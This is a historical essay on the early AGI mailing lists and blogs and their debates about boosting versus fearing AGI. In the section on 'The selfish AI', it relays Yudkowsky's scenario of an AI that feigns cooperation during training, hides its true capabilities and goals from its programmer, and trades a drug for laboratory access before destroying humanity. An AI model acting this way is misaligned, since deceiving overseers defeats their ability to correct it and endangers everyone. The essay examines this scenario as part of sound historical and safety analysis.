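# Promotion and Warning in the Early Online AGI Communities, and What Later Institutions Inherited

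## The mailing lists and blogs, and who wrote on them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can do roughly any cognitive task a person can. Around 2000, most academics in artificial intelligence worked on narrower problems, such as playing chess or recognizing speech, and many of them thought the larger goal disreputable. The field's founders had promised thinking machines within a generation, and that time had passed without them. People who still wanted to build AGI, or who feared what would happen if somebody did, had almost no journals, conferences or grants of their own, so a few hundred of them argued on a handful of mailing lists and later on two blogs.

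Their job notices give some idea of the money involved. In February 2002 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel sought people to join Novamente, his AGI project. In *New Novamente team members sought* (Goertzel, 2002), he described a 300-page manuscript of the design and admitted that he was "not terribly optimistic" about finding anyone. That December the entrepreneur Peter Voss, in *Seeking additional team members for AGI project* (Voss, 2002), offered one or two people full-time work in Los Angeles for a little cash and mainly "equity and satisfaction". Two years later, in *Artificial General Intelligence Research - Help Wanted* (Goertzel, 2004), Goertzel complained that paying for the work out of commercial consulting was "massively" too slow.

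### From the Extropians list to LessWrong

The Extropy Institute opened the oldest of the venues, the Extropians list, in 1991. Extropianism was an exuberant kind of transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to escape ageing, death and the limits of the human brain. AI was one of many topics on the list, along with nanotechnology, freezing the dead for later revival, and the ethics of a stateless society.

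By 1999 one of the regulars, nineteen-year-old Eliezer Yudkowsky, wanted something more practical. Yudkowsky (1999), in *LIST: Singularitarians*, praised the Extropians as "extremely intelligent people throwing off sparkles of concentrated future shock", but repeated the usual complaints that their list had too little about what to do now, too many poor posts, and nobody with the resources to do anything. His new list was for people who wanted to bring about the Singularity (the arrival of smarter-than-human intelligence) "as fast as possible". He vetted every subscriber, but expected to relax his standards for "any random millionaire" who might be interested, because the movement had more brains than money. He also ruled out nearly all discussion of ethics and any debate on whether a future was desirable in principle, so subscribers were not supposed to ask whether smarter-than-human intelligence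 should be built at all.

Yudkowsky opened SL4 the following winter. Its first email went out on 6 February 2000, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a wiki chronology. The name is short for "Shock Level Four", from a scale on which Yudkowsky ranked people by how much of the future they could contemplate calmly. Yudkowsky (2000) explained in *Re: META: How many Transhumanist Moms and Dads?* that someone at level two could discuss galactic exploration without being shocked, and he put New Agers, who were still impressed by pyramids, at about minus three. Level four meant superintelligence and the Singularity, and he expected subscribers to start from there. In *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, Yudkowsky (2002) called SL4 a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" list, and moderators enforced that policy.

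Julian Assange (2000), who later founded WikiLeaks, also wanted a more selective list. The day before SL4's first email, he asked the Extropians whether they had a filtered version of theirs, without the "area 51 debutantes".

Goertzel's AGI list, which was running by 2002, was for people building AGI. Members compared designs and compiled inventories of serious AGI projects. *AGI Mail-archiv (excerpt on AIXI)*, a page of extracts on the mathematician Marcus Hutter's website, shows what the discussion was like. The extracts are about AIXI, Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideally intelligent agent, and do not mention safety. One poster explains that a bounded version of AIXI would search through every program up to a fixed length and run the one that best served its goal. The result would in theory be close to the best possible, but the amount of computation needed to try all the programs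 may be enormous. Another poster is less worried, and estimates that ordinary silicon could achieve "at least human-level AGI" this way.

The lists shared many readers. In June 2006, Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, answered Yudkowsky with a single message, *Re: Two draft papers* (Hibbard, 2006), addressed to SL4, the AGI list, the Extropians' chat list and the discussion list of the World Transhumanist Association.

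That autumn the argument began moving to blogs. The economist Robin Hanson started Overcoming Bias in November 2006, and Yudkowsky wrote there almost daily. The blog was about errors in human reasoning, and AI gradually became a topic. Yudkowsky also wanted to recruit people. In 2003 he had told SL4 that the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), which he had co-founded in 2000, needed "extremely bright programmers", and that he hoped to attract them with a book on rationality. Timelines presumes that this plan became the Sequences, the long series of essays he wrote mostly for Overcoming Bias. In late 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky debated on the blog how suddenly AI might improve itself, and they later republished the posts as a book.

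LessWrong followed in February 2009, seeded with Yudkowsky's old posts. Its official subject was also rationality, though SIAI openly valued it as a place to find recruits. Writers on both blogs could reach people who would never have subscribed to a mailing list, and activity on SL4 fell sharply as a result. By March 2011 LessWrong was about a thousand times as active as SL4, and one SL4 subscriber was proposing that the list be shut down.

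### The vocabulary

Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 article on future technology and its dangers. He meant systems that could replace human brains in work such as running a factory, piloting an aircraft or planning a battle, whether or not they were conscious. The phrase did not catch on. Goertzel recounts in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on approaches to human-level AI under the working title "Real AI". He emailed friends to ask for a less controversial title, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". In an interview with MIRI, as SIAI later renamed itself, Goertzel conceded that the old title was too edgy, since narrow AI is real AI too. He also hoped that a milder name would help funders and journal editors take the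 work seriously.

This account may be a little too simple. Voss (2001), in *Artificial General Intelligence Workshops*, was already advertising his company's "AGI model" to potential investors on the Extropians list in December 2001. When Yudkowsky (2002) cited his own chapter of the book in *Re: The nature of academia* in November 2002, the book was still titled "Real AI", with "Artificial General Intelligence" in the subtitle. Most likely the phrase circulated among a small group of friends for a year or so before the book established it.

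*Singularity* means the expected point at which smarter-than-human intelligence makes change too fast to foresee. Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, popularized the idea in 1993. It rested on an argument the statistician I. J. Good had made decades earlier, that a machine better than people at designing machines could design an even better one, which could then do the same.

People who accepted that loop still disagreed about its speed. In a *hard takeoff*, AI jumps from roughly human to vastly superhuman ability too fast for anyone to intervene. In a *soft takeoff*, it gets there gradually. *RE: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (Hibbard, 2003) quotes Goertzel calling this the "most key point" in a dispute about safety on SL4 in May 2003. Speed matters because a soft takeoff lets engineers watch early systems go wrong and correct them, while after a hard one people may have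 to live or die with whatever goals the first system has.

*Friendly AI* was Yudkowsky's name for AI designed so that its goals stay good for humans as it improves itself. The capital F marks a technical term, since an AI could have a friendly manner even if its goals drifted as it rewrote its own code. *Existential risk*, a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom brought into use in 2002, covers both human extinction and the permanent loss of humanity's future. It includes a tyranny that could never be overthrown, but not a war that killed millions and left the survivors able to rebuild.

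### The writers

Yudkowsky, born in 1979, had no university education and never worked in industry. He first tried to hasten the Singularity, then to protect humanity from a badly designed one. In 2000 Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI, attended one of Yudkowsky's talks. Minsky had been suggesting that a machine told to settle the Goldbach Conjecture, an old problem about prime numbers, might kill everyone to prevent interference. Yudkowsky (2000), in *Re: 'friendly AI' research*, judged that Minsky "hasn't gotten very far" and said he had written him off.

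Goertzel came to AI from mathematics. He ran the company Webmind, then Novamente, and in 2008 launched OpenCog, an open-source AGI project. He wanted to build AGI himself and to create a research field where others could try without embarrassment.

Shane Legg, a New Zealander, worked for Goertzel and then studied under Hutter in Switzerland. He and Hutter collected more than seventy definitions of intelligence from the research literature. In those years Legg was trying to define a superintelligent machine in exact, measurable terms. He later co-founded DeepMind.

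Hibbard thought that brains work by reinforcement learning, or learning from reward. He considered rules such as Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics hopelessly ambiguous, and proposed instead to build machines whose reward was the long-term happiness of all people. He spent years defending that proposal against Yudkowsky and against descriptions of it that he considered unfair.

Richard Loosemore, a cognitive scientist, wrote on SL4 and the AGI list in the mid-2000s. He believed that a mind is a complex system whose behaviour nobody can derive mathematically from its parts, so he disagreed with people who hoped to prove an AI safe. He expected stable good behaviour to come from a great many weak constraints acting together, and thought the usual picture of an AI controlled by one explicit goal was mistaken.

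Hanson had worked on AI at Lockheed and NASA before he earned a doctorate in social science and became an economist at George Mason University. He expected machine intelligence to transform the economy, perhaps through software copies of human brains, and doubted that a single project could leap ahead of everyone else. He defended the view that forecasts about AI should resemble forecasts about other technologies.

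Wei Dai, a cryptographic engineer, ran a mailing list about the theory that all possible universes exist. On SL4 and LessWrong he worked on decision theory and criticised other people's plans for Friendly AI, often Yudkowsky's, without offering a rival programme.

Two attitudes recur in what these people wrote. *Boosterism* here means promoting AGI as near, feasible and good, to win money, talent and respect for it. *Risk concern* is the view that AGI could cause catastrophe and that this should change what people build or say. The writers' own messages make it difficult to sort them into a camp of boosters headed by Goertzel and a camp concerned about risk headed by Yudkowsky.

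In *Quasiperiodic Ben-blather*, Goertzel (2001) warned Yudkowsky in January 2001 that even AIs programmed to be warm towards people might end up indifferent to them, and that this indifference could be "an inexorable attractor". Yudkowsky's book-length *Creating Friendly AI* appeared that year and printed Goertzel's endorsement of it as the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in many years. Yet in the recruiting notice of February 2002, Goertzel promised a system "capable of initiating a hard takeoff", offering as an attraction the event that made other people want a theory of safety first. Three months later, Goertzel (2002) returned to machine morality, arguing that the programs of the day raised no serious moral issue, because a human operated them and took the blame, but that AGI would act for itself.

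Goertzel never settled into either role. Ten years later, in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) thought it unlikely that any method could guarantee Friendliness, and recommended improving the odds while development went ahead. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), his debate with SIAI's director that same year, began with a list of points they agreed on, including that humanity was on "a risky course".

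Yudkowsky is also hard to classify as a promoter or a warner. Timelines records that SIAI's declared mission at its founding was to "create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Goertzel was its director of research from 2007 to 2010. The main disagreements were about how large the danger was, how much anyone could work out in advance, and whether builders should wait. Hanson was neither promoting AGI nor especially frightened of it.

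### What survives, and who is missing

Most of the early Extropians list is gone. Its first subscribers paid to belong and agreed not to copy messages to outsiders. In June 1999 Harvey Newstrom, a veteran of the list, mentioned that nobody had archived the early days, and Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: Nextropians*, compared the loss to the burning of the Library of Alexandria. The public copies begin in 1996. Anyone who still has older messages would need permission from everyone involved to release them, so there is almost no public record of the years in which Hanson and Bostrom joined. The later Extropians messages and those on SL4 are much better preserved, partly because Wei Dai put copies of both online.

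Dates need checking even where the messages exist. Goertzel later recalled starting the AGI list in 2004, which cannot be right, because Hibbard's *SIAI critique* (2003) was sent to that list a year earlier. On 5 April 1999, Yudkowsky announced that his Singularitarian list would launch on 11 April, but he wrote "March 11th" in the charter below the announcement, and Timelines repeats the error. Recollections of who came up with an idea can also be uncertain. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) reports that when old Extropians met online in January 2026 to debate AI, both Yudkowsky and the researcher Anders Sandberg said they might have invented the famous thought experiment about an AI that destroys humanity because it wants only to make paperclips.

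Some exchanges are easiest to read in copies that participants kept. Hibbard saved his arguments with Yudkowsky on his university's website. Each man quoted the other at length before replying, so the copies include both sides, though Hibbard chose what to save. The extracts on Hutter's site have no names or dates, and only a fuller copy of the thread shows that the man explaining AIXI was Goertzel, writing to James Rogers in November 2002. Later blog posts leave out more. *Goertzel on Friendly AI* reduces an essay by Goertzel to a few sentences that Hanson selected and joined with ellipses.

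Much of the discussion was never public. Yudkowsky asked the Singularitarians to treat one another's messages as semi-confidential. Rogers, in the same exchange about AIXI, hinted at a flaw in the theory but said he was not free to explain it. SIAI published almost none of its technical research from 2005 to 2007, partly for fear of speeding up AGI. The surviving record is therefore weighted towards what people were willing to say in front of strangers, and both commercial secrecy and worry about danger gave them reasons to hold back about AGI.

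About 200 people read SL4 in September 2002, and some of them wrote little or nothing. The list's rules told newcomers to lurk for a week or read old messages before posting, and discouraged one-line replies, so an ordinary "I agree" seldom reached the archive. Later accounts quote perhaps a dozen writers. They leave out other subscribers, such as Greg A (2000), who proposed in *Re: washington post article* to extend "humanity's control of the universe" with technology that his own company was developing. The messages are good evidence of who made an argument, when, and how opponents answered, but poor evidence of how many subscribers believed it. The number of messages people posted is also a bad guide to their influence. Peter Thiel posted in these circles too and is little remembered for his emails, but he later became an important donor to SIAI.

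## 1996 to 2001: from speeding up AI to making it friendly

In 2000 MIRI, which now wants governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, set out under the name SIAI to reach it as fast as possible. In an account of its own history written more than twenty years later, MIRI describes this early aim and explains that the founders assumed "that greater-than-human intelligence entails greater-than-human morality". If that were true, the AI would be morally better than its makers, so there would be no safety problem to solve and the main way to fail would be to build it too late.

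Yudkowsky began writing about the Singularity at seventeen. *Timelines* dates the first version of "Staring into the Singularity" to November 1996 and his first design for a superhuman AI to 1998. On New Year's Day 2000, he told the Extropians that he had worked out how to reach the Singularity. Yudkowsky (2000), in *SITE: The Plan to Singularity*, announced a document of about 400 kilobytes, gave 2010 as the target date, and signed off "Welcome to the millennium."

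### The case for haste

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) was trying to win a race against nanotechnology, which at the time meant machines that could build almost anything molecule by molecule, including copies of themselves. He expected powerful organizations to turn it into weapons as soon as it worked. He admitted that the resulting collapse was hard to picture in detail, but he thought it would probably kill most of humanity, with a significant chance that nobody would survive.

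He judged the race by a measure he called "Current Rate No Singularity", the year in which a technology would arrive if nobody hurried it and none of its rivals came first. He gave nanotechnology even odds of arriving by 2010 or earlier. He expected AI in 2020 and uploading, the copying of a human mind into a computer, in 2040. Without extra effort, AI would arrive ten years after nanotechnology. But AI was easy to invest in and fairly easy to speed up, so he thought a determined effort could close that gap, though nothing could close the thirty-year gap for uploading. He therefore wanted AI by 2010 and preferably by 2005, and he did not think people were in a position to be "picky, at all, about what kind of Singularity we get".

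He said himself that these dates were guesses. The most important one was wrong, since nobody had built nanotechnological weapons of this kind by 2010, and nobody has since. Without that deadline, the excuse for the Plan not being picky is much weaker, though its other reason for haste remains, which is that about 150,000 people die every day.

Yudkowsky planned to start with ordinary business software. He wanted to give away a core AI program and a new programming language called Flare, get companies to use them for writing and debugging code, and let the resulting industry do much of the work. A dedicated team would then build Elisson, a "seed AI" that would start out less intelligent than a person and redesign itself. In the plan's final stage, the Singularity Institute quietly rents a supercomputer and Elisson rapidly surpasses human intelligence. Using a small laboratory in the institute's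 basement, it develops full nanotechnology in perhaps a couple of days. Tiny machines spread unseen until they can disable nuclear weapons and stop riots, and the daily toll of deaths "comes to a screeching halt". Yudkowsky guessed that the project needed about $100,000 to get started.

He had much less to say about what Elisson should want. Its makers would try to explain to it the goal of "better thinking". His "nightmare scenario" was that the institute's board would lose its nerve at the last moment and demand "unworkable Asimov Laws", and he thought that a mature board would accept the risk of leaving the seed AI alone. He considered how to program its goals a question for engineers, and he trusted whoever understood the AI best to decide, because such a person was unlikely to do anything "blatantly suicidal". He also doubted that it mattered whether a grown-up mind had started as a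 human baby or as an AI.

Yudkowsky's advice against meddling is hard to understand unless he believed that intelligence brings goodness, though he does not argue for this in the Plan. The Plan does argue that even an AI of unknown character is a better bet than a nearly certain war, but that argument depends entirely on the nanotechnology forecast.

In December 1998, Yudkowsky argued on the Extropians list that a superintelligence should choose its own morality. Bostrom raised the main objection, that a system could be highly intelligent and have no motive to act morally. Philosophers now call this view the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom also thought that the deaths that occur each day had to be weighed against all the minds that might ever live.

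### Publicity and opponents

Yudkowsky hoped that most people would hear about the Singularity only after it had happened. In August 1999 he assured the Extropians that it would be over "before anyone has time to panic". That October, in *>H: The next 100 months*, Yudkowsky (1999) imagined the institute announcing an AI test in July 2007 with a press release full of "technobabble" that never mentioned the Singularity. In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky (2000) worried that the result would be "a madhouse" if the change happened in public and took longer than a few milliseconds.

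The Plan turned this into a strategy. Its safest path required rich believers in Silicon Valley, "no interference from politicians", no television fad about the Singularity, and "citadels of technophobia worrying about something else". Yudkowsky thought this was probably too much to hope for. He argued that the Singularity was such a striking idea that somebody would publicise it anyway, so his side should spread a favourable version first.

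He proposed to do this in layers. Magazine articles would stay vague about what a superintelligence might do and point curious readers to websites with more detail. His rule for the articles, "Invariance under the whole story", was that a reader who went on to the full version should not feel that the short one had been a lie. Writers could put the exciting parts before the risks, but they could not use a reader's excitement to persuade him that there were no risks. This is stricter than the rules most publicity follows, but the plan would still control how the public finds out that a small group hopes to "bring about the end of the human condition", and it would give the public no say in the matter.

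Yudkowsky knew of no group that directly opposed the project, but he planned for opposition. He thought Singularitarians should resist attempts to regulate AI, and evade the rules if resistance failed. They should keep copies of their work offshore and be able to move to Australia or China. If the United States banned AI altogether, they might have to go underground, with anonymous programmers exchanging encrypted code. He had already given up a plan to run the final program across the internet, largely because such a public effort would attract opposition.

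In August 2000 Yudkowsky came across the Turning Point Project, a campaign against genetic engineering, nanotechnology and AI. He could not decide whether technologists should now work "quietly and unobtrusively" or could be as public as they liked because their enemies had already noticed them.

### Bill Joy's essay

The public alarm that he wanted to avoid had already begun in March, and it came from inside the computer industry. Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, had written much of the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, the cover story of *Wired*'s April issue, Joy (2000) warned that the technologies his own work was helping to create might end the human species. A subscriber forwarded to SL4 a *Washington Post* report that called the warning striking because it came from an inventor rather than a critic of technology.

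Joy worried about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics because all three could produce things that copy themselves. Unlike a bomb, which goes off once, an engineered germ or a runaway machine can multiply. Nuclear weapons had also required rare materials and closely guarded information, whereas Joy expected small groups, or even individuals, to be able to misuse the new technologies with knowledge alone. He called this danger "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". Finally, companies were developing these technologies for profit and in competition with one another, and Joy wrote that there was "no profit in publicizing the dangers".

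Joy relied mostly on other people for his arguments about AI. He took the prospect of robot industries outbidding humans for matter, energy and space from the roboticist Hans Moravec. He also used a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, that the inventor Ray Kurzweil had quoted in a book. Kaczynski expected people to let machines make more and more decisions until switching them off "would amount to suicide". Neither scenario requires anyone to give a machine a bad goal, the danger Yudkowsky would soon write about. Joy added a conclusion from his own career trying to make software reliable, that "we tend to overestimate our design abilities".

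Joy considered leaving Earth and building defensive shields, but rejected both. He thought the shields would be at least as dangerous as the things they guarded against. That left relinquishment, his term for giving up the most dangerous technologies and "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". His model was the relinquishment of biological weapons. The United States had given them up unilaterally, reasoning that they took enormous effort to create but that others could then copy them easily, and an international convention followed in 1972. Joy conceded that inspection would be harder this time, because the dangerous work would look much like legitimate commercial work, and that it would intrude on privacy and trade secrets.

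The precedent is weaker than Joy made it sound, because the Soviet Union signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention and went on running a large secret weapons programme. Joy was also as wrong as Yudkowsky about how soon nanotechnology would arrive. His point about incentives has held up better, since companies competing for profit went on to build the most capable AI. He also saw that a danger could grow out of many steps that each looked sensible.

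### The transhumanist replies

Before most of the Extropians had read Joy's essay, M. E. Smith predicted that many of them would dislike it, because Joy thought the end of humanity "can and should be prevented". Somebody replied that the end of "humanity as we know it" differed from the end of all humanlike intelligence. Many transhumanists looked forward to the first. Another subscriber called the essay "pretty standard Luddite stuff" and was sad to find it in the heart of Silicon Valley. But Ken Clements expected it to be "a watershed event". On Politech, a mailing list about technology and politics, McCullagh (2000), in *FC: Bill Joy suggests limits to freedom and research*, passed on a note from Peter Trei of RSA Security, who urged people to take Joy seriously as a man with "reputation capital to burn".

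The fullest reply came in May from Max More, the philosopher who spoke for the Extropy Institute. In *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), More argued that relinquishment could not work. Six billion people would never agree to give up technologies that promised both cures and military power, and governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are easier to detect. If only the responsible countries stopped, they would leave the technologies to "those full of hatred, resentment, and authoritarian ambition". He wanted open societies to move faster and build defences as they went.

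More's second argument was that relinquishment would be wrong even if it could work. He argued that any delay would harm people, because billions were ill or hungry and everybody was ageing. He called death from old age the "serial extinction of humanity". He also found mere survival "ethically and spiritually inadequate", and said that better odds of survival did not by themselves justify relinquishment. Evidence about the size of the danger could not have settled this part of his quarrel with Joy, because they disagreed about what humanity should want.

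More gave some ground on AI, granting that runaway superintelligence had received less attention than nanotechnology and that transhumanists "must continue to address this issue". He mainly suggested that people merge with their machines gradually, so that humans and machines would never become opposing sides. That would help only if AI improved slowly enough for people to keep up.

He also accused Joy of "scaring a public already unreasonably afraid". This complaint recurs throughout the replies, and the people who made it had seen research bans firsthand. More recalled that after scientists in Scotland cloned a mammal, President Clinton and other leaders immediately moved to ban human cloning. In 2001 Congress was considering a Human Cloning Prohibition Act. Kurzweil Library's *Techies vs. Neo-Luddites* reports that Ronald Bailey, a writer for *Reason* magazine, warned that the act would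 also block stem-cell research. Bailey also attacked the precautionary principle, which he summed up as "regulate first and ask questions later". Under this principle, regulators may act against a threat before science has fully established it.

People who measured delay in lives lost could easily conclude that a frightening magazine article might lead to deaths. Applying this reasoning to AI meant extrapolating from biology. In the Plan, Yudkowsky had judged a complete ban on AI research unlikely in the United States unless the Singularity became a major public issue. On that view, publicity could lead to a ban, and Joy had just generated a great deal of it.

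The public reaction did not reassure them. *Responses to Joy in Wired* (2000), a message to the Extropians that June, describes ten pages of letters from 85 of the magazine's readers. The writer had expected the readers to attack Joy "as we have done here", and was disappointed that most of the letters were favourable. More (2000) had already sent his side of the argument to the media in a press release, *Extropy Institute responds to Bill Joy*. By February 2001 one Extropian was recommending cruder methods: "Oversimplify, overdramatize the issue", find the least appealing opponents and "turn them into Hitler".

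In the same thread Yudkowsky defended Joy's view that the threats were "more or less real" and rejected only his remedies, which he called unworkable. Both men had started from a fear of self-copying weapons. Joy did not trust anyone to design a safe way through, so he wanted everyone to stop. Yudkowsky did not believe that everyone would stop, because one of his rules of planning was to assume that somebody in any large group will do what you fear. He wanted to build a machine that could restrain all the others, so the outcome would depend on that machine's goals.

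### SIAI and the first disagreement with Goertzel

Yudkowsky founded SIAI with Brian and Sabine Atkins on 27 July 2000, according to Timelines. SIAI's tax returns give its purpose as creating a "Friendly" AI, which seems to contradict MIRI's later account of a group that only wanted to speed up AI. Timing may explain the difference, since charities file these returns after the year they cover, and SIAI began accepting donations under its tax exemption in April 2001. The wording probably dates from when Yudkowsky was already writing about Friendliness.

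On 1 September 2000 Yudkowsky marked large parts of the Plan obsolete because he now thought that a small private team could design a seed AI without an industry behind it. This was his first change of plan, and it had nothing to do with danger. The following January he told the Extropians that he had "figured out how to build the darn thing myself" on a cluster of ordinary computers. Samantha Atkins, a fellow subscriber, asked where she could find the project plans and the funding.

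The new plan made the AI's goals more important, whether or not he saw it that way. Under the old plan, thousands of programmers would have spent years working with weaker AIs before anyone ran Elisson. Now a few people would write a program that might surpass human intelligence soon after it started to work.

By the autumn Yudkowsky was working on a section about Friendly AI for his design document. On 24 October 2000 he wrote to the Extropians that he and Goertzel had been trading comments on the subject on SL4. He said Goertzel seemed to imagine an AI that grows more intelligent slowly and "still operates within the context of a human economy". Yudkowsky expected "very-rapid-transcendence". He hoped either to persuade Goertzel of this or to get him to agree "that it makes sense to overdesign for that scenario".

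The second request is more interesting because Goertzel could have granted it without changing his forecast, just as an engineer may design a bridge for a flood he does not expect. The extra safety work would be partly wasted if Goertzel was right about the speed, but indispensable if he was wrong. Bailey had objected to much the same precautionary reasoning in regulators, though here the builders would apply it to themselves. The message does not mention that extra design takes time, and in January Yudkowsky had thought there was hardly any to spare.

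The message gives only Yudkowsky's side, and both men were still waiting to read each other's documents. Their longer exchange began on SL4 in January 2001.

### *Creating Friendly AI*

Yudkowsky released a draft of *Creating Friendly AI* in April 2001 and the finished version on 15 June. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) applied the term "Friendly AI" to every AI able to make real-world plans, however far it surpasses the human level. Designers therefore cannot rely on the AI being too stupid to cause trouble, or on its believing something false, because both safeguards will fail as it improves. They should also assume that nobody can restrain it by force. This means they need to build an AI that does not want to do harm.

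Yudkowsky spent much of the text arguing against imagining AIs as people, including in a section titled "Selfishness is an Evolved Trait". Humans are selfish, resent their masters and hit back because natural selection favoured ancestors who did. An AI has no such ancestors, so he dismissed the robot uprisings seen in films. But an AI will not inherit the kindness and sense of fairness that evolution also gave humans, so somebody has to design whatever takes their place.

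A list of rules is not enough, because no programmer can foresee every situation. Yudkowsky imagined a country with a violent political conflict over which side of the road to drive on. Both parties want fewer accidents and disagree only about which side is safer. A Friendly AI controlling traffic would need to understand that shared goal and then find out which side is safer, and it could learn neither from an order to keep left.

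In his next example, someone asks an AI to solve the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, and it turns the whole solar system into computing equipment, exterminating humanity in the process. The story frightens people, he observed, because they know at once that this is not what the person wanted. Humans make such judgements using a lot of mental machinery they never notice. An AI without that machinery would have no reason to stop, but one that fully understood it might not need crude prohibitions. The previous October he had dismissed Minsky for worrying about almost exactly this case. Eight months later his own catalogue of possible failures listed it as "Subgoal Stomp".

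Much of the rest proposes mechanisms of this kind. The central idea is that the AI should treat what its programmers tell it about right and wrong as evidence about a goal they may have described badly. This gives it a reason to accept corrections, which an AI that took its first instructions as final would have a reason to resist. Ideally it would act well "even if all programmers get the Friendly action wrong".

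Yudkowsky kept some of the old optimism, since he still expected the AI to end up with a better moral philosophy than its makers. He no longer expected this to happen without careful design, but he wrote as if careful design would be enough. MIRI dates its turn to the problem to around 2003, so in 2001 he had probably made only part of that turn. He had not accepted Joy's remedy either, since his policy chapter marks both regulation and relinquishment with a minus sign.

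The finished text carried two endorsements, from Eric Drexler and Goertzel. Drexler, whose book *Engines of Creation* had made nanotechnology famous, credited SIAI with starting work on one of the "greatest remaining blank spots" in how people picture the future. Goertzel praised the intelligence of the writing, but did not say that he agreed with it or that anyone building an AI should wait for a theory like this one.

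## 2001 to 2004: does a theory of safety have to come before the machine?

In January 2001 Goertzel warned that AIs might drift into indifference. Someone, apparently Yudkowsky, replied that the first AIs able to copy themselves should be Friendly enough to make their offspring Friendly too. Goertzel strongly suspected that they would be, but doubted it for "the 99'th generation after that". He was fairly relaxed about the machine he meant to build, though two years later Yudkowsky tried to convince him that it was the one to worry about.

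They argued about it on the AGI list in 2003, probably early in the year. LessWrong readers later remembered the discussion as being from 2003. Much of it concerns AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, and his *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2007) first appeared as a technical report dated 17 January 2003.

Yudkowsky had reached the view he was pressing on Goertzel only a few months earlier, in late 2002. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) recalled that he did not say "Stop" in 2001, even after noticing the problem of Friendly AI, because he had not felt "on a gut level, that Nature was allowed to kill me". He had always worn a seat belt, but he had grown up thinking of the future as indestructible.

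### Learning by raising a machine

Yudkowsky began by writing out what he took Goertzel to believe, and invited corrections. In this summary, Goertzel expected both the AI and its programmers to learn about machine morality from experience. The programmers would raise a young AI, give it feedback on moral questions and reinforce the right behaviour, and they would discover the deeper issues along the way. As Yudkowsky understood him, Goertzel also thought that nobody could realistically work out an elaborate theory in advance, that the hard part was getting AI to work at all, and that anyone who managed that would learn how to make it moral.

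Goertzel called this "almost a good summary" but said it missed "the extent of my uncertainty". He was not at all sure that an informal theory would be good enough, but he did not yet know whether builders needed a systematic one, or whether anyone knew enough to formulate it. He expected to find out by experimenting with AGI systems, which might one day make it clear that nobody could proceed safely without a systematic theory. He said Legg was more hopeful about learning from mathematics alone, whereas he thought the mathematics would become really useful only once it developed alongside practical work.

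Much of engineering has developed this way. People built steam engines for decades before there was a science of heat, and they learned from the boilers that burst. Yudkowsky replied that Goertzel was relying on experience even to tell him whether he needed a theory, and that he could not know this without having one. He agreed that experience would solve some of the problems, enough for a programmer "to feel really enthusiastic about all the progress being made". But he thought experience would not expose a certain class of basic mistakes. If the programmer's expectations contained one of these mistakes, the AI would keep doing what the programmer expected until it was too late.

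This is too strong as a general principle, since people often discover they need a theory when something happens that they cannot explain. Yudkowsky's case depends on some mistakes producing no surprises, so he had to show how such a mistake might work.

### The selfish AI

He imagined a programmer who believes that all morality rests on rational self-interest and that an AI can improve itself at most linearly, by roughly the same amount each year. The programmer therefore builds an absolutely selfish AI, expecting it to learn that cooperation serves its own interests.

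At first the young AI behaves well for selfish reasons, as the programmer's theory predicts. It depends on the programmer for most of its information, and the programmer tells it that cooperating is in its interest and punishes it when it does anything else. But to explain why selfish agents should cooperate, the programmer also has to explain deception, because some forms of cooperation exist to guard against it, and so the AI learns what deception is and how it can be useful.

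Once it is intelligent enough, the AI notices that the programmer has two facts wrong. A superintelligence gains more by turning people into "computronium", matter rearranged to compute, than by trading with them, and the AI's own intelligence is not growing linearly. It has no reason to mention either discovery. Instead it presents, as its current thinking, a plausible theory in which humans and AIs become enormously wealthy through trade. It works out that the programmer expects it to become about as clever as Einstein, so it offers something an Einstein might offer, a much better antibiotic, if it is allowed to experiment with making proteins. Yudkowsky then writes, "A year later, the solar system is pure computronium." He thought it would take much less time, but allowed a year because Goertzel expected slower progress.

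Evidence helps to decide between two explanations only if one makes it more likely than the other. An AI that cares about people will behave well in training, but so will a selfish AI that knows it depends on its trainer. A programmer who starts out thinking the two equally likely should therefore still think so after a thousand days of good behaviour. Goertzel's plan to learn from experience can work only if the two kinds of AI behave differently at some point while the programmer can still intervene.

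They might, because an AI that improves slowly would probably attempt some clumsy deceptions first, which would alert the programmer that something was wrong. The story leaves out this stage. It also begins with a programmer who makes the AI selfish on purpose, which Goertzel did not intend to do. And a programmer who could examine the AI's internal workings would not have to judge it by its behaviour alone. The example is a good reason to distrust a clean record, but it does not show how likely the disaster is. Goertzel answered similarly. "Clearly this could happen", he wrote, but nothing he had read of Yudkowsky's led him to even a rough estimate of the probability.

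Yudkowsky replied that nobody could formally prove such a thing, because it depended on the kinds of mistakes people tend to make. He said that every mistake about AI morality he had come across so far would, if followed through, lead to such a silent failure. He did not say how many mistakes he had come across, and he was the only judge of where each one led.

### AIXI as a test

Yudkowsky also complained that people with intuitive theories could dismiss any objection. When he told Hibbard that learning from rewards was not enough to make an AI Friendly, Hibbard said he was overlooking one of the learning algorithms. Goertzel could always say that Novamente would not behave like the AI in the example. Yudkowsky therefore wanted to argue about a system that nobody could change during the discussion.

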